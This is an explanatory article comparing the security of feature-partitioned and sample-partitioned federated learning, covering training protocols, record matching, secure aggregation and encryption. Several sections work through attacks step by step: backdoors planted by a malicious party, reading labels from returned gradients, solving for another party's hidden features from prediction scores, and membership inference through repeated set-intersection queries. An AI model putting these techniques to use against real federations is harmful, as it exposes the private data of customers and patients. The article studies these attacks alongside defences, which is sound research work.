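# Why feature-partitioned (vertical) federated learning has different security problems from sample-partitioned federated learning

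## How splitting data by samples or by features changes what the parties exchange

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations holding it. Researchers at Google introduced the term in 2016 with phones in mind. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed that each phone improve a shared model using its own photos or typed text and send back only the resulting changes to the model.

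Companies have a related problem because a bank and a shop, for example, may know different things about the same people. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Machine Learning*, widened the term "federated learning" to cover organisations and classified the systems by how the data is divided among the participants. In sample-partitioned (horizontal) federated learning, each party holds different samples described by the same features. In feature-partitioned (vertical) federated learning, each party holds different features of the same samples. The two arrangements need different training protocols, and the protocol determines which messages an attacker could read or falsify and which a defender could inspect.

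### One table, two cuts

The table below lists four invented bank customers to illustrate the difference. Each row is a sample. The last column holds the label, which the model should learn to predict, and the four columns before it hold the features.

| Customer | Monthly income | Card debt | Online orders per month | Share of orders returned | Repaid loan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3,100 | 200 | 6 | 5% | yes |
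| Ben | 2,400 | 1,900 | 14 | 30% | no |
| Chloe | 4,000 | 0 | 2 | 0% | yes |
| Dev | 2,700 | 800 | 9 | 10% | yes |

When the table is split by rows, a northern bank serves Ana, Ben and Chloe, a southern bank serves Dev, and both banks record every column. Yang and colleagues also use two regional banks as their example, because such banks do similar business and have few customers in common. When the table is split by columns, one bank has the income, card debt and repayment record of all four people, and an online shop in the same city has their orders and returns.

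*From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) defines both splits formally. The complete data are pairs $(x^i, y^i)$ of features and label, indexed by $i \in I$. When the data are split by samples, party $k$ holds the complete pairs for its own subset $I_k$ of the indices. When they are split by features, party $k$ holds a fragment $x^i_k$ of every sample in $I$. This definition also lets the parties divide the labels, though in most systems one party holds them all.

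*SecureBoost* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2019) calls the party with the labels the active party and the others passive parties. In the example, the bank is the active party and the shop is a passive party. The active party usually also coordinates the training, and it may have no features of its own. According to *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022), a federation split by samples may include a vast number of phones or a few institutions, while one split by features typically includes a few organisations.

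### A round of federated averaging

With the row cut, every client can run the whole model on its own, inputs and labels included. Federated averaging, the method of McMahan and colleagues, relies on this. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Each chosen client then makes several passes over its own rows. For every small batch $b$ of rows it computes the gradient of the loss $\ell$ (the loss measures the model's error, and the gradient gives the rate at which the error changes with each parameter) and takes a small step downhill:

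$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Client $k$ sends its new parameters $w^k_{t+1}$ to the server. If all clients take part, the server forms the average

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1},$$

in which $n_k$ is the number of rows at client $k$ and $n$ the total. The northern bank has three of the four rows, so its copy counts for three quarters. The server sends out the average and the next round begins.

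Averaging two neural networks parameter by parameter can work if both started training from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues tested this on pairs of small digit-recognition networks, training each network on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network. Federated averaging gives the parties the same starting parameters in every round.

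If each client takes only one step, using all of its rows at once, averaging the models is equivalent to averaging the gradients. This is why papers use "parameters", "updates" and "gradients" almost interchangeably for what clients send. After the last round, each client has the finished model and, as Bourgerie and colleagues note, can make predictions independently. The northern bank, for example, can score a new applicant without contacting anyone.

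### Alignment, training and prediction on split columns

None of this works when the data is split by features. The shop has no labels, so it can't compute a loss to minimize. Its parameters apply to order counts and the bank's apply to debts, so averaging them would be meaningless.

Before training, the shop and the bank must also match their records so that row 2 describes the same person in both datasets. This step is called entity alignment, and the regional banks could skip it. If both sides use the same reliable identifiers, they can use a cryptographic technique called private set intersection to find the identifiers they share while keeping the rest hidden.

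Names and birth dates may not match exactly across databases. Hardy, Henecka and colleagues (2017), in *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data via entity resolution*, give the example of a Klara Jovel in one database and a Clara Jovel with the same birth date in the other. They also cite a census operation in which exact matching would have missed a quarter of the true matches. In their system, each party cuts the personal details into short strings of characters, hashes the strings into a sequence of bits and sends the bits to a third party, the coordinator. The coordinator pairs the records whose bits are most similar, tells each side how to reorder its table, and supplies an encrypted list of ones and zeros that marks which rows have a match. Training can then ignore the unmatched rows without either side knowing which they are. The one small exception is that the owner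 of the longer table has to drop surplus rows and so learns that those had no match.

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a negotiation before these exchanges begin. The active party defines the task, recruits the passive parties and agrees on payment and model design with them. The passive parties also agree to stay on for prediction after training.

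A training round then runs as follows, in notation close to that of Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*. The active party chooses a batch of aligned customers. For each of them, party $k$ feeds its own features $x_k$ into its bottom model $f_k$, which has parameters $\theta_k$, and obtains an embedding, a list of numbers:

$$z_k = f_k(x_k; \theta_k).$$

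The passive parties send their embeddings to the active party. The active party puts all $K$ of them through the top model $g$, which may have parameters $\varphi$ of its own, and gets a prediction

$$\hat{y} = g(z_1, \dots, z_K; \varphi).$$

It compares the prediction with the true label $y$ and computes the loss $\ell(\hat{y}, y)$. From here the calculation runs backwards. The active party updates $\varphi$ by gradient descent. It also works out $\partial \ell / \partial z_k$, the rate at which the loss would change if each number in $z_k$ moved slightly, and sends this to party $k$. That is all party $k$ needs from outside, because it knows how its embedding depends on its own parameters. By the chain rule of calculus,

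$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_k} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} \cdot \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial \theta_k}, \qquad \theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \eta\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_k}.$$

For a neural network this is ordinary backpropagation, with a company boundary running through the middle of the network.

When data is split by features, the parties exchange values about particular customers, whereas clients in federated averaging exchange copies of a model. A federated averaging client sends the same amount each round however many rows it has. For one of the small networks that McMahan and colleagues tested, that is 199,210 numbers, one per parameter. With a feature split, the amount grows with the number of customers. A shop whose embeddings are ten numbers long sends 1,000 numbers for a batch of 100 customers and receives 1,000 back, and in the basic protocol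 it repeats this for every batch. Liu and colleagues' 2022 survey describes variants in which the parties make several local updates between exchanges to reduce communication.

After training, each party has the parameters for its own features and none has the whole model, so they must also work together to make predictions. When a new applicant comes to the bank, the bank sends the applicant's identifier to the shop. The shop runs its bottom model and returns an embedding, and the bank completes the prediction with the top model. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an insurer that needs new embeddings from a healthcare centre and a maker of wearable devices each time it assesses an applicant.

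### Top models that add and top models that learn

The simplest top model has nothing to train. It adds the parties' outputs and converts the sum into a prediction. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no questions, fits this form exactly, because it scores a customer by a weighted sum of features and a sum splits cleanly between parties:

$$\theta^\top x = \theta_A^\top x_A + \theta_B^\top x_B.$$

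Suppose the shop's weighted sum for Ana is 0.5 and the bank's is 0.3. The bank adds them and passes the total, 0.8, through the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, in this case a 0.69 chance that Ana repays. She did repay, so the label is 1. Under the usual loss for this method, the gradient with respect to the sum is the prediction minus the label, or −0.31. The bank sends this gradient to the shop, which multiplies it by Ana's order count and by her return rate to get the gradients for its two weights. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Khan, ten Thij and Wilbik, 2022) sets out the same procedure for any number of parties.

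The top model can instead have trainable layers. In the version Zhao and colleagues describe, the active party joins the embeddings into one long list and feeds it to a neural network, which can learn how the parties' features interact (for instance, that many orders matter only when debt is high). Under plain addition, every party receives the same gradient, because a small change in any one output has the same effect on the total. With trained layers, the gradient passes through the weights that the top model attaches to each embedding, so the shop and the bank generally receive different values for the same customer.

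The literature has no settled names for these variants. Liu and colleagues' 2022 survey uses "splitVFL" for a trainable top model and "aggVFL" for one that only aggregates. The 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues uses the same labels to distinguish whether the active party has features. *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2024) also allows a trusted server to run the top model in place of the active party.

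### Degrees of honesty and tools for privacy

The security of either protocol depends on how the parties behave. A semi-honest party, also called honest-but-curious, follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from what it receives. A malicious party may also deviate from the protocol, for example by sending false embeddings or updates.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets a server learn the sum of the clients' updates but no single update. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) starts from a simple version in which each pair of clients agrees on a random mask that one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two banks have the updates 4 and 9 and agree on the mask 20, they send 24 and −11, and the server gets the total of 13. The full protocol still works when up to a third of the clients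 drop out partway through.

Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted numbers. The additive kind, common in feature-partitioned systems, lets anyone turn the encryptions of $u$ and $v$ into an encryption of $u + v$, or multiply an encrypted number by a known one, but only the holder of the private key can read the result. However, Hardy and colleagues put the addition of two encrypted numbers at a hundred to a thousand times slower than ordinary addition.

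Yang and colleagues show how this protects the exchange in linear regression, with a third party that creates the keys. The shop encrypts its weighted sums and sends them to the bank. The bank adds its own sums, subtracts the labels and returns the encrypted errors. Each side multiplies the errors by its own features to get an encrypted gradient, then adds a random mask. The third party decrypts the masked gradients and sends them back, and each side removes its mask. Additive encryption cannot handle the exponential in logistic regression's loss, so Hardy and colleagues replace that loss with a quadratic approximation.

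Tree models use the same kind of encryption but reverse the direction of the first message. A decision tree sorts customers by comparing their features with thresholds, and training it means choosing good thresholds. In the SecureBoost system of Cheng and colleagues, the active party first sends out two encrypted numbers per customer, the first and second derivatives of the loss. Each passive party groups the customers by the values of its own features, adds up the encrypted numbers in each group and returns the totals. The active party decrypts them and picks the best split among all parties. The party with the chosen feature keeps the threshold in a private lookup table and reports which customers fall on each side, while the active party records only which party to ask at that point in the tree. Cheng and colleagues prove that the resulting trees match those trained on pooled data.

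When features are split between parties, the parties must work through a decision tree together to make a prediction. In one example, the active party first checks whether a customer's monthly bill payment is below 5,000. The customer paid 4,367, so the prediction follows the left branch, where the active party's record identifies a passive party for the next check. That party compares its own feature with its own threshold, and the process continues until it reaches a leaf.

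Differential privacy adds noise to a computation so that any given output is almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record is in the data. Stronger guarantees need more noise, which usually reduces accuracy. Differential privacy can be combined with secret sharing. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) describes a protocol in which the parties split their bottom models' outputs into secret shares, which reveal nothing until enough of them are combined, and distribute the shares among several servers. The servers compute the gradients on the shares and add the noise before they release anything.

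## What each party can see, alter and check

The two training protocols already determine much of what an attacker can do. The table below compares the access they give each party.

| | Split by samples | Split by features |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Every client has them for its own rows | Usually only the active party has them |
| Model parameters | Every client receives the whole model | Each party has its own bottom model, and the active party also has the top model |
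| Content of a message | A model trained on many rows | One embedding or gradient per customer |
| Effect of a false message | Averaging dilutes it | It goes undiluted into the top model |
| Matching of customers | None | Before training and for each prediction |
| Prediction | Each client predicts alone | All parties contribute |
| What the defender can test | Each client's complete model, unless secure aggregation hides it | Embeddings, but not the features or bottom model behind them |
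| Removing a suspect | The server leaves out its updates | The active party usually has to rebuild the model |

### Access during training and prediction

*Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning* (Liu, Yi and Chen, 2020), an early comparison of the two cases, starts with what the attacker knows. When the data is split by samples, a malicious client knows all the features, labels and parameters, so it can relabel some of its own rows and train on them. A malicious passive party in the feature-partitioned case has only some of the features and parameters, and may have no labels.

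Averaging, however, reduces a client's influence on the shared model. The southern bank in the earlier example has one of the four rows, so its model counts for a quarter of the average. To move a shared parameter by 1, it has to move its own copy by 4. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that a client can deliberately scale up its update until its own model replaces the shared one. The shop doesn't need to scale up its embedding for Ana, because the embedding has its own places in the top model's input and is not averaged with any other party's numbers.

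The passive party also keeps its influence after training. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) note in *ADI* that when clients predict alone, other participants can affect the prediction only by having corrupted the model beforehand. The shop, by contrast, could behave honestly throughout training and then send a false embedding for a single loan applicant. Pang and colleagues study inputs of this kind that override the other parties' features.

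The active party can also attack, by changing the labels of chosen customers and sending out gradients computed from the false labels. The passive parties have no labels to check these gradients against. Liu, Yi and Chen think a passive party is more likely to attack in practice. But the active party is the greater privacy concern, because in the basic protocol it receives every embedding in readable form, linked to a particular customer.

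### What matching the records reveals

Entity alignment creates a leak that sample-partitioned learning does not have. Hayashitani, Mori and Teranishi (2024), in *Survey of Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning*, rate the risk of leaking identities as "none" for data split by samples and "high" for data split by features.

*A Survey on Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) counts hashing among the methods that are not safe enough for matching customers. If both sides hash their customers' phone numbers and compare the results, either side could look up the other's entire customer list, because there are few enough possible phone numbers to hash them all.

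Private set intersection prevents this, but it normally shows both sides which customers they share (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *Vertical Federated Learning without Revealing Intersection Membership*). The shop would learn which of its shoppers have an account at the bank. A hospital's patient list is itself confidential. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) gives the example of an addiction treatment programme, where merely confirming that someone's record is in the data can violate that person's privacy. When the bank sends an applicant's identifier to the shop for a prediction, the shop also learns that the bank is dealing with that person now.

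A small firm loses more from this than a large one. Liu, Zhang and Wang (2020), in *Asymmetrical Vertical Federated Learning*, observe that when a company serves almost everyone, finding out that a person is its customer tells you very little. Their protocol therefore protects the smaller party by mixing decoys into the shared list. The decoys are customers of the large party only, and a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls their number:

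$$\frac{\text{names on the list}}{\text{shared customers}} = \left(\frac{\text{customers of the large party}}{\text{shared customers}}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

Suppose a payment company has a million customers, 10,000 of whom are also customers of a small lender. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the ratio is 10, so the company sees 100,000 names, each with a one-in-ten chance of being the lender's customer. During training the lender sends encrypted zeros, or other values that don't affect the result, for the 90,000 decoys. Because of the encryption, the company can't distinguish these from real values. The company loses some of its own privacy, however, because the lender learns the decoys' names. At $\lambda = 1$ the lender gets the company's whole customer list.

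Sun and colleagues' system hides from the bank and the shop which customers they share. The two jointly turn the identifiers of everyone who is a customer of either into encrypted codes. Each can recognise its own customers' codes but can't tell which of those codes the other recognises. They then train on all the codes, so the shop has to invent features for customers it doesn't know, and the bank has to invent missing labels.

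The invented data must look real, or it reveals the secret. Sun and colleagues tested this on Criteo, a set of about 45 million online advertising records, with half of one party's data invented at a time. They measured how well an outlier detector could separate real from invented data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector scored about 0.98 when random numbers replaced embeddings, but 0.51 when the passive party copied the features of a randomly chosen real customer. For missing labels, the active party assumed that the person had not clicked, and the detector scored about 0.58. Filling in labels this way works only for yes-or-no tasks where one answer is much more common.

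The invented data moderately reduced the model's performance. When both parties had to invent half of their data, the model's score for ranking clicks above non-clicks was 1.3% lower than with training on the real matches alone, and at 95% invented data it was 5.1% lower. Computing time can be a bigger problem. For example, two companies with a million customers each and 10,000 in common would train on nearly two million rows instead of 10,000.

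*IDCloak* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra rows by keeping the joined table secret from everybody. Each party receives a secret share of a table that contains only the shared customers, in shuffled order. Earlier methods with the same aim handled only two parties, depended on a helper server not colluding with anyone, or left filler rows in the table that could triple the training time. Chen and colleagues tested their system with two to six parties. It protects the identities even if all parties but one pool what they have seen, provided they follow the protocol. The parties must then train on secret shares, which takes much more computation than training on readable numbers.

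Both of these systems still reveal how many customers the parties share. One count is fairly harmless, but an attacker who can repeat the matching with different lists can work out who is in the other party's data. Jiang, Du and Yan (2023), in *AnonPSI*, give an example with eight people and two queries:

- The first query covers all eight and returns 3, so three of them are in the other party's data.
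- If the attacker next asks about four of the eight, the answer identifies people only when it is 0 or 3. A 0 clears the four in the query and a 3 clears the four left out. On average this settles the status of 0.57 people.
- If the attacker asks about two people instead, an answer of 0 or 2 settles both. This happens more often, and the average rises to 0.93.

Guo, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tried such attacks in three realistic scenarios and identified between 2.0 and 72.7 members on average. The attacker does better with some idea of who is likely to be a member. In a simulation of COVID-19 contact tracing, an attacker with this information found about 26 tokens of infected patients in 135 runs.

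These experiments concern services that count or add up data about shared customers, such as tools for measuring advertising. A federation that matches its records once and then trains for a year gives an attacker far fewer chances, though matching them again for every retraining adds more. Encryption doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker follows the protocol and only chooses its input. Limiting the number of runs does help, and Jiang and colleagues mention a cap of 15 queries a day. *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) proposes that both parties add a random number of dummy records, so that the count satisfies differential privacy.

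Security proofs for the training stage often leave out how the parties match their records. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning*, for example, treats this alignment as a separate problem and assumes that it has already been done.

### Inspecting clients' updates, or hiding them

In federated averaging, each client sends the server a model that the server can run. The server can measure the model's accuracy on validation data (labelled examples kept out of training) or compare it with the other clients' models. *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (Mi, Sun and colleagues, 2022) takes the second approach. It compares the clients' gradients piece by piece, looks for pieces with an unusual distribution, and drops the clients with the most outliers.

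Both checks can miss a backdoor. A backdoor leaves the model's answers to ordinary examples intact, so testing on validation data without the trigger won't reveal it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues built attacks that evade comparison by adding a penalty to the attacker's loss for anything the server's detector would flag as unusual. The resulting models got past detectors that measured the difference in direction between a client's model and the shared one.

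The server's access also threatens the clients. *DisAgg* (2026) explains that a server that can inspect an update can try to infer the private data behind it, and that secure aggregation exists to prevent this. But secure aggregation also hides malicious updates. In the earlier example with masks, the server learned only that the two banks' updates added up to 13, which would also be true if one bank had sent 100 and the other −87. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that secure aggregation makes their attack easier, because the server can neither spot an abnormal update nor trace it to a client.

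Eight years later, Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *Giskard*, still describe the two goals as "fundamentally in tension". Robust aggregation has to compare individual contributions, for example to find their median, and privacy tools hide those contributions. Researchers have found several partial ways out:

- Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SAFELearning*, divide the clients into random groups and show the server the sum for each group. A poisoned update can make its group's sum stand out, while each honest client stays hidden among the others in its group.
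- Touat and colleagues find an approximate median without revealing any update. For each parameter they pick a value in the middle of the possible range, and every participant reports secretly whether its own number is at or below that value. Small committees add up the answers on secret shares, with some noise, and the total shows which half of the range contains the median. The search repeats in that half. The method tolerates dishonesty in up to a quarter of the participants, and the experiments went up to a million participants.
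- In *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026), devices vote on whether each parameter should go up or down, and the system works out the majority under encryption.

The conflict is more practical than logical, at least when data is split by samples. All three methods rely on the clients' numbers being comparable. Every client sends a value for the same parameter, so a median or a majority is meaningful. When the features are split, the third number in the shop's embedding has no counterpart at the bank, so the other parties can't outvote a dishonest one in the same way.

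### What an active party can check

Zhao and colleagues point out that the active party in the basic protocol can examine, store and alter every embedding before passing it to the top model, and can also alter the gradients it returns. It has a separate record from each party for each customer, a level of detail that a server in federated averaging never gets.

The bank can't see Ana's orders, so it can't tell whether the shop computed her embedding from them or made it up. It also can't test the shop's bottom model on an invented customer, such as one with fifty orders a month. It can only name a real customer and accept whatever the shop sends back. By contrast, a server that holds a client's complete model can run it on any input, any number of times.

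Validation data has the same weakness as before, and the suspected party now helps run the test. The active party can measure the joint model's accuracy on customers kept out of training, but the shop supplies its part of the input for each of them. Liu, Yi and Chen reject validation as a general defence because a backdoored model also does well on ordinary samples. In one of their experiments, on the image collection NUS-WIDE, the trigger was a text feature that occurred in only 102 of 40,000 test samples. Even if the model got all 102 wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by about a quarter of a percentage point.

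Comparing the parties' embeddings with each other is more promising. The active party sees everyone's embeddings and each passive party sees only its own, so an attacker can't easily tell what would look consistent with the rest. If customers with Ben's kind of bank record nearly always have a certain kind of shop embedding, a very different one is worth checking. But this works only as far as the parties' features are related, so a party's data becomes harder to check as it contributes more new information. The bank wants the shop's data because it contains things that the bank doesn't know.

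The active party also needs to know what normal embeddings look like. Zhao and colleagues found that all the defences they reviewed that were designed specifically for split features rely on reference embeddings known to be clean. An active party can't count on having those, since a malicious party may have been sending false values from the first batch. Existing attacks, however, are not very subtle. One keeps its false embeddings no larger than the largest clean ones, yet Zhao and colleagues found that a simple cutoff at the 99th percentile would easily catch them.

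The attacker's ignorance may help the defender more than any of these checks. A passive party can take part without knowing what the model predicts, how many classes there are or what they mean. Zhao and colleagues argue that every attack they reviewed assumes knowledge of this kind that a real attacker would be unlikely to have. Liu, Yi and Chen disagree about one such assumption, and think that getting the label of a single sample is usually not too difficult. Both can be right, depending on the federation. A shop that works with a bank can probably guess that the model concerns credit, and one of its employees may well have a loan there. A maker of wearable devices that receives only identifiers and gradients knows much less. What a party knows also depends on the protocol. In the systems that Pang and colleagues describe, the coordinator returns each prediction to all the parties.

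Cryptography can hide the embeddings from the active party, but vertical federated learning then also faces the conflict between privacy and inspection. If the top model only adds the embeddings, the active party needs just their sum, and masks like those in secure aggregation could hide the individual embeddings. A trained top model needs each embedding separately. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* uses secret shares so that no single server can read an embedding, but this means nobody can notice a strange one. The paper assumes that all clients are semi-honest, so it does not defend against false embeddings. Stronger cryptography could force the parties to compute correctly, but it would not show that their input features were true.

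### The cost of removing a party

A server in federated averaging can drop a suspicious client between rounds. The shared model keeps the same structure and the other clients continue training, so wrongly dropping an honest client does little harm. Dropping an attacker may not undo all the damage, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor can survive for many rounds after the attack.

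If the bank removes the shop, its top model loses some of the input it was trained on. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the active party typically has to rebuild the whole system. The remaining parties have to train again, and the bank loses whatever the shop's features added to its predictions. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider it more useful to limit an attack's effect than only to detect it.

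Their conclusion is too strong for some systems. *CoPur*, by Liu, Xie and colleagues, describes sensors that send embeddings to a central computer, and a method that can fill in for sensors that send nothing. The method first trains a network to capture the patterns in complete sets of embeddings. When some embeddings are missing, it looks for a complete set that fits these patterns and agrees with those it received. The answer is exact if only one such set exists. A phone and a watch on the same person may well meet this condition, but the bank and the shop probably don't, because two people with identical bank records can have quite different shopping habits. The method also assumes that the training was free of attacks, which is more reasonable for sensors under one owner than for separate companies.

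### Split features and small federations

Studies of sample-partitioned learning often assume thousands or millions of phones, whereas Pang and colleagues report that most real designs for feature-partitioned learning have two parties and none has more than four. Comparisons between the two therefore often change the number of parties as well as how the data is split.

Two regional banks that split their data by rows would have several of the same problems as the shop and the bank. Secure aggregation would not protect either one's update from the other. If one bank's update is 4 and it learns that the total is 13, it can work out that the other's is 9. Taking the median would not filter out a false update, because the median of two numbers is their average, and a server can't tell which of two conflicting updates is false. Removing one bank could mean losing half the data. Both banks would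 also take part in every round, whereas a server with millions of phones picks a random few each time and may rarely pick the attacker. Hiding an update within a total, outvoting a false one and removing a participant without losing much data all depend on having many participants. Even so, each of the two banks would keep a complete model that it could use alone.

Adding parties helps less in a feature split than in a sample split. With many parties, such as the 16 in one dataset of Zhao and colleagues' 2026 backdoor benchmark, some of the parties' features are more likely to overlap, which makes cross-checking and repair easier. But the parties still have to match their customers, and Chen and colleagues note that this is harder with more than two parties because some may collude. Because the data is split by feature, each party also still sends values about individual customers and takes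 part in every prediction, and no two bottom models are interchangeable.

According to Liu, Yi and Chen, one party holds the labels because labels such as diagnoses or credit scores are expensive to obtain and exist at only one or a few organisations. The active party and the contract determine whether the passive parties know the task.

Security also depends on who takes part. Phones can join a large federation with little check on who controls them, while companies sign agreements and have reputations to lose. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* therefore assumes that the organisations running its servers will follow the protocol, because they would lose more by cheating than they could gain. The same reasoning applies to a shop that supplies features to a bank, or to two banks that split their data by rows. But to enforce its contract with the shop, the bank would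 have to show that an embedding was false, and without the raw features, its only evidence may be that the embedding is an outlier.

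## What mathematics shows about leakage from exchanged values

The shop sends outputs that depend on its features, and the bank returns gradients that depend on its labels. For simple models, a few lines of algebra show how much each side can work out about the other's data. That amount depends mostly on whether the observer sees one customer's values or a mixture, and on whether it knows the model that produced them.

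### Reading a label from a gradient

Suppose the model chooses among several classes and the top model only adds the parties' outputs. Each party sends one number per class, and the sums $h_1, h_2, \dots$ are the class scores. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{h_j}}{\sum_i e^{h_i}}.$$

The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class $y$:

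$$\ell = -\ln p_y = -h_y + \ln \sum_i e^{h_i}.$$

Differentiating the last term with respect to $h_j$ gives $p_j$ for every class. The term $-h_y$ contributes $-1$, but only for the true class. So

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_j} = \begin{cases} p_j & \text{if } j \neq y \\ p_j - 1 & \text{if } j = y. \end{cases}$$

Because the top model only adds its inputs, every party receives exactly this gradient. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the entry for the true class is negative and all the others are positive. If the model predicts $p = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$ and the true class is 2, the active party returns $(0.2, -0.5, 0.3)$. The passive party can read the label from the position of the negative entry, and it can recover the model's whole prediction by adding 1 to that entry.

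Liu, Yi and Chen describe this leak and note that a passive party can use the labels to plant a backdoor. The method doesn't need an accurate model, so it works from the first batch. In the earlier loan example, Ana's gradient was negative because she repaid, while Ben's would be positive. The shop may not know which sign means repayment, but it can work that out if it knows one customer's label.

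Trainable layers in the top model remove this simple reading. By the chain rule, party $k$ now receives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = J_k^\top (p - e_y),$$

where $e_y$ is a list of zeros with a 1 at the true class, and $J_k$ records how much each class score changes with each number in the party's embedding. Suppose the shop's embedding has two numbers, and the top model gives them the weights $(1, -1)$ for class 1, $(2, 1)$ for class 2 and $(0, 1)$ for class 3. In the example above, the shop would receive $(-0.8, -0.4)$. It gets two negative numbers for three classes, and it doesn't know the weights that mixed them.

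Liu, Yi and Chen recommend such layers, and in their tests a layer of 32 nodes raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 95.7% to 97.1%. But the gradient still depends on the label. In this example, two customers with the same label and the same predicted probabilities would have identical gradients. Attackers have used such patterns to infer labels through trained top models, and other attacks work against encrypted protocols.

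### Solving for features from a prediction

Information can also leak in the other direction, even if cryptography hides every intermediate value. In *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020) assume that the active party gets only the trained model, its own features and the final scores. It may know the names, types and ranges of the other party's features, but not how their values are distributed.

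With logistic regression, the score $v$ satisfies

$$v = \sigma(\theta_{\text{own}} x_{\text{own}} + \theta_{\text{hidden}} x_{\text{hidden}} + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $b$ is a constant called the bias. The active party can undo $\sigma$, because its inverse is $\ln\frac{v}{1-v}$. Take weights of 0.5 and 0.8, a bias of −1, an own feature of 1 and a score of 0.6. Then

$$0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.8\,x_{\text{hidden}} - 1 = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.405,$$

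so the hidden feature is about 1.13. With two hidden features, the same equation would leave a whole line of possible pairs. The shop in the loan example has two features, order count and return rate, so the bank couldn't pin them down from a yes-or-no score alone. It could narrow the options, however, because an order count has to be a whole number.

More classes give the attacker more equations. With $c$ classes there are $c$ scores, and the difference between the logarithms of two scores equals the difference between the weighted sums behind them. This yields $c - 1$ separate linear equations. Luo and colleagues conclude that the attacker can recover the hidden features exactly if

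$$d_{\text{hidden}} \leq c - 1,$$

where $d_{\text{hidden}}$ is their number. (The equations must also be independent of each other.) In their example with three classes, a bank knows that a customer is 25 and earns 2,000, and it receives the scores 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049. From these it calculates a deposit of 8,011.8 and 3.046 online purchases. The true values are 8,000 and 3, and the small errors come from rounding.

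The experiments agree with the algebra. On a motor diagnostics dataset with 11 classes and 48 features, the error was zero when up to 10 features were hidden. Beyond the limit, the attacker takes the smallest solution to the equations. This estimate was still much better than random guessing on some datasets, but its error grew quickly on a bank marketing dataset.

For a decision tree, the attacker uses its own features to rule out some branches and the predicted class to rule out some endpoints. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, a customer's age and income reduce five possible paths to two, and the predicted class leaves only one. That path shows that the customer's deposit is above 5,000, but not the exact amount. The attack requires the active party to know all the thresholds, so it doesn't work on SecureBoost, where the passive parties keep theirs private.

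Neural networks and random forests (large sets of trees that vote) are too complicated to solve this way. Luo and colleagues instead have the attacker collect many predictions and train a second network, the generator. The attacker:

1. feeds its own features and some random numbers into the generator, which outputs a guess at the hidden features;
2. runs the known model on its own features together with the guess;
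3. compares the resulting score with the real one and adjusts the generator to reduce the difference.

The attack doesn't require any real hidden values. A forest has no gradients to guide the adjustment, so the attacker first trains a neural network to approximate the forest.

These reconstructions are much rougher. With features scaled to run from 0 to 1 and 40% of them hidden, the attack on a logistic model for the bank data had a mean squared error of 0.122, which means a guess was typically off by about a third of the feature's range. Random guessing had an error of 0.246, but it is a weak comparison because the scatter of the guesses adds to their error. Always guessing 0.5 would have scored roughly 0.16 to 0.18 on the same data. The attack does better when the hidden features are related to the attacker's own, when it has more predictions to learn from, and when the target is a neural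 network. On two datasets with a tenth of the features hidden, the attack on forests put more than 80% of the inferred values on the correct side of the trees' thresholds.

### Blurring the scores

An obvious defence is to release less precise scores. Luo and colleagues found that rounding to one decimal place ruined the equation-solving attack, but rounding to three hardly affected it. Rounding had little effect on the generator, because it learns from the overall pattern of many predictions. Luo and colleagues also argue that differential privacy doesn't suit this problem, because it would force the model to give all customers almost the same score.

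Madabushi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *PRIVEE*, propose to distort the scores but keep their order. A trusted coordinator calculates the scores and multiplies each by a random number before releasing it. In the simplest version, the multiplier for class $j$ is

$$1 + u_j \sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ now sets the strength of the distortion. The coordinator draws $u_j$ from a higher part of the range between 0 and 1 when the class has a higher score. With two classes and $\sigma = 4.8$, a value that the paper's settings imply, it multiplies the higher score by something between 3.4 and 5.8 and the lower by something between 1 and 3.4. The order can't change, so the predicted class can't either.

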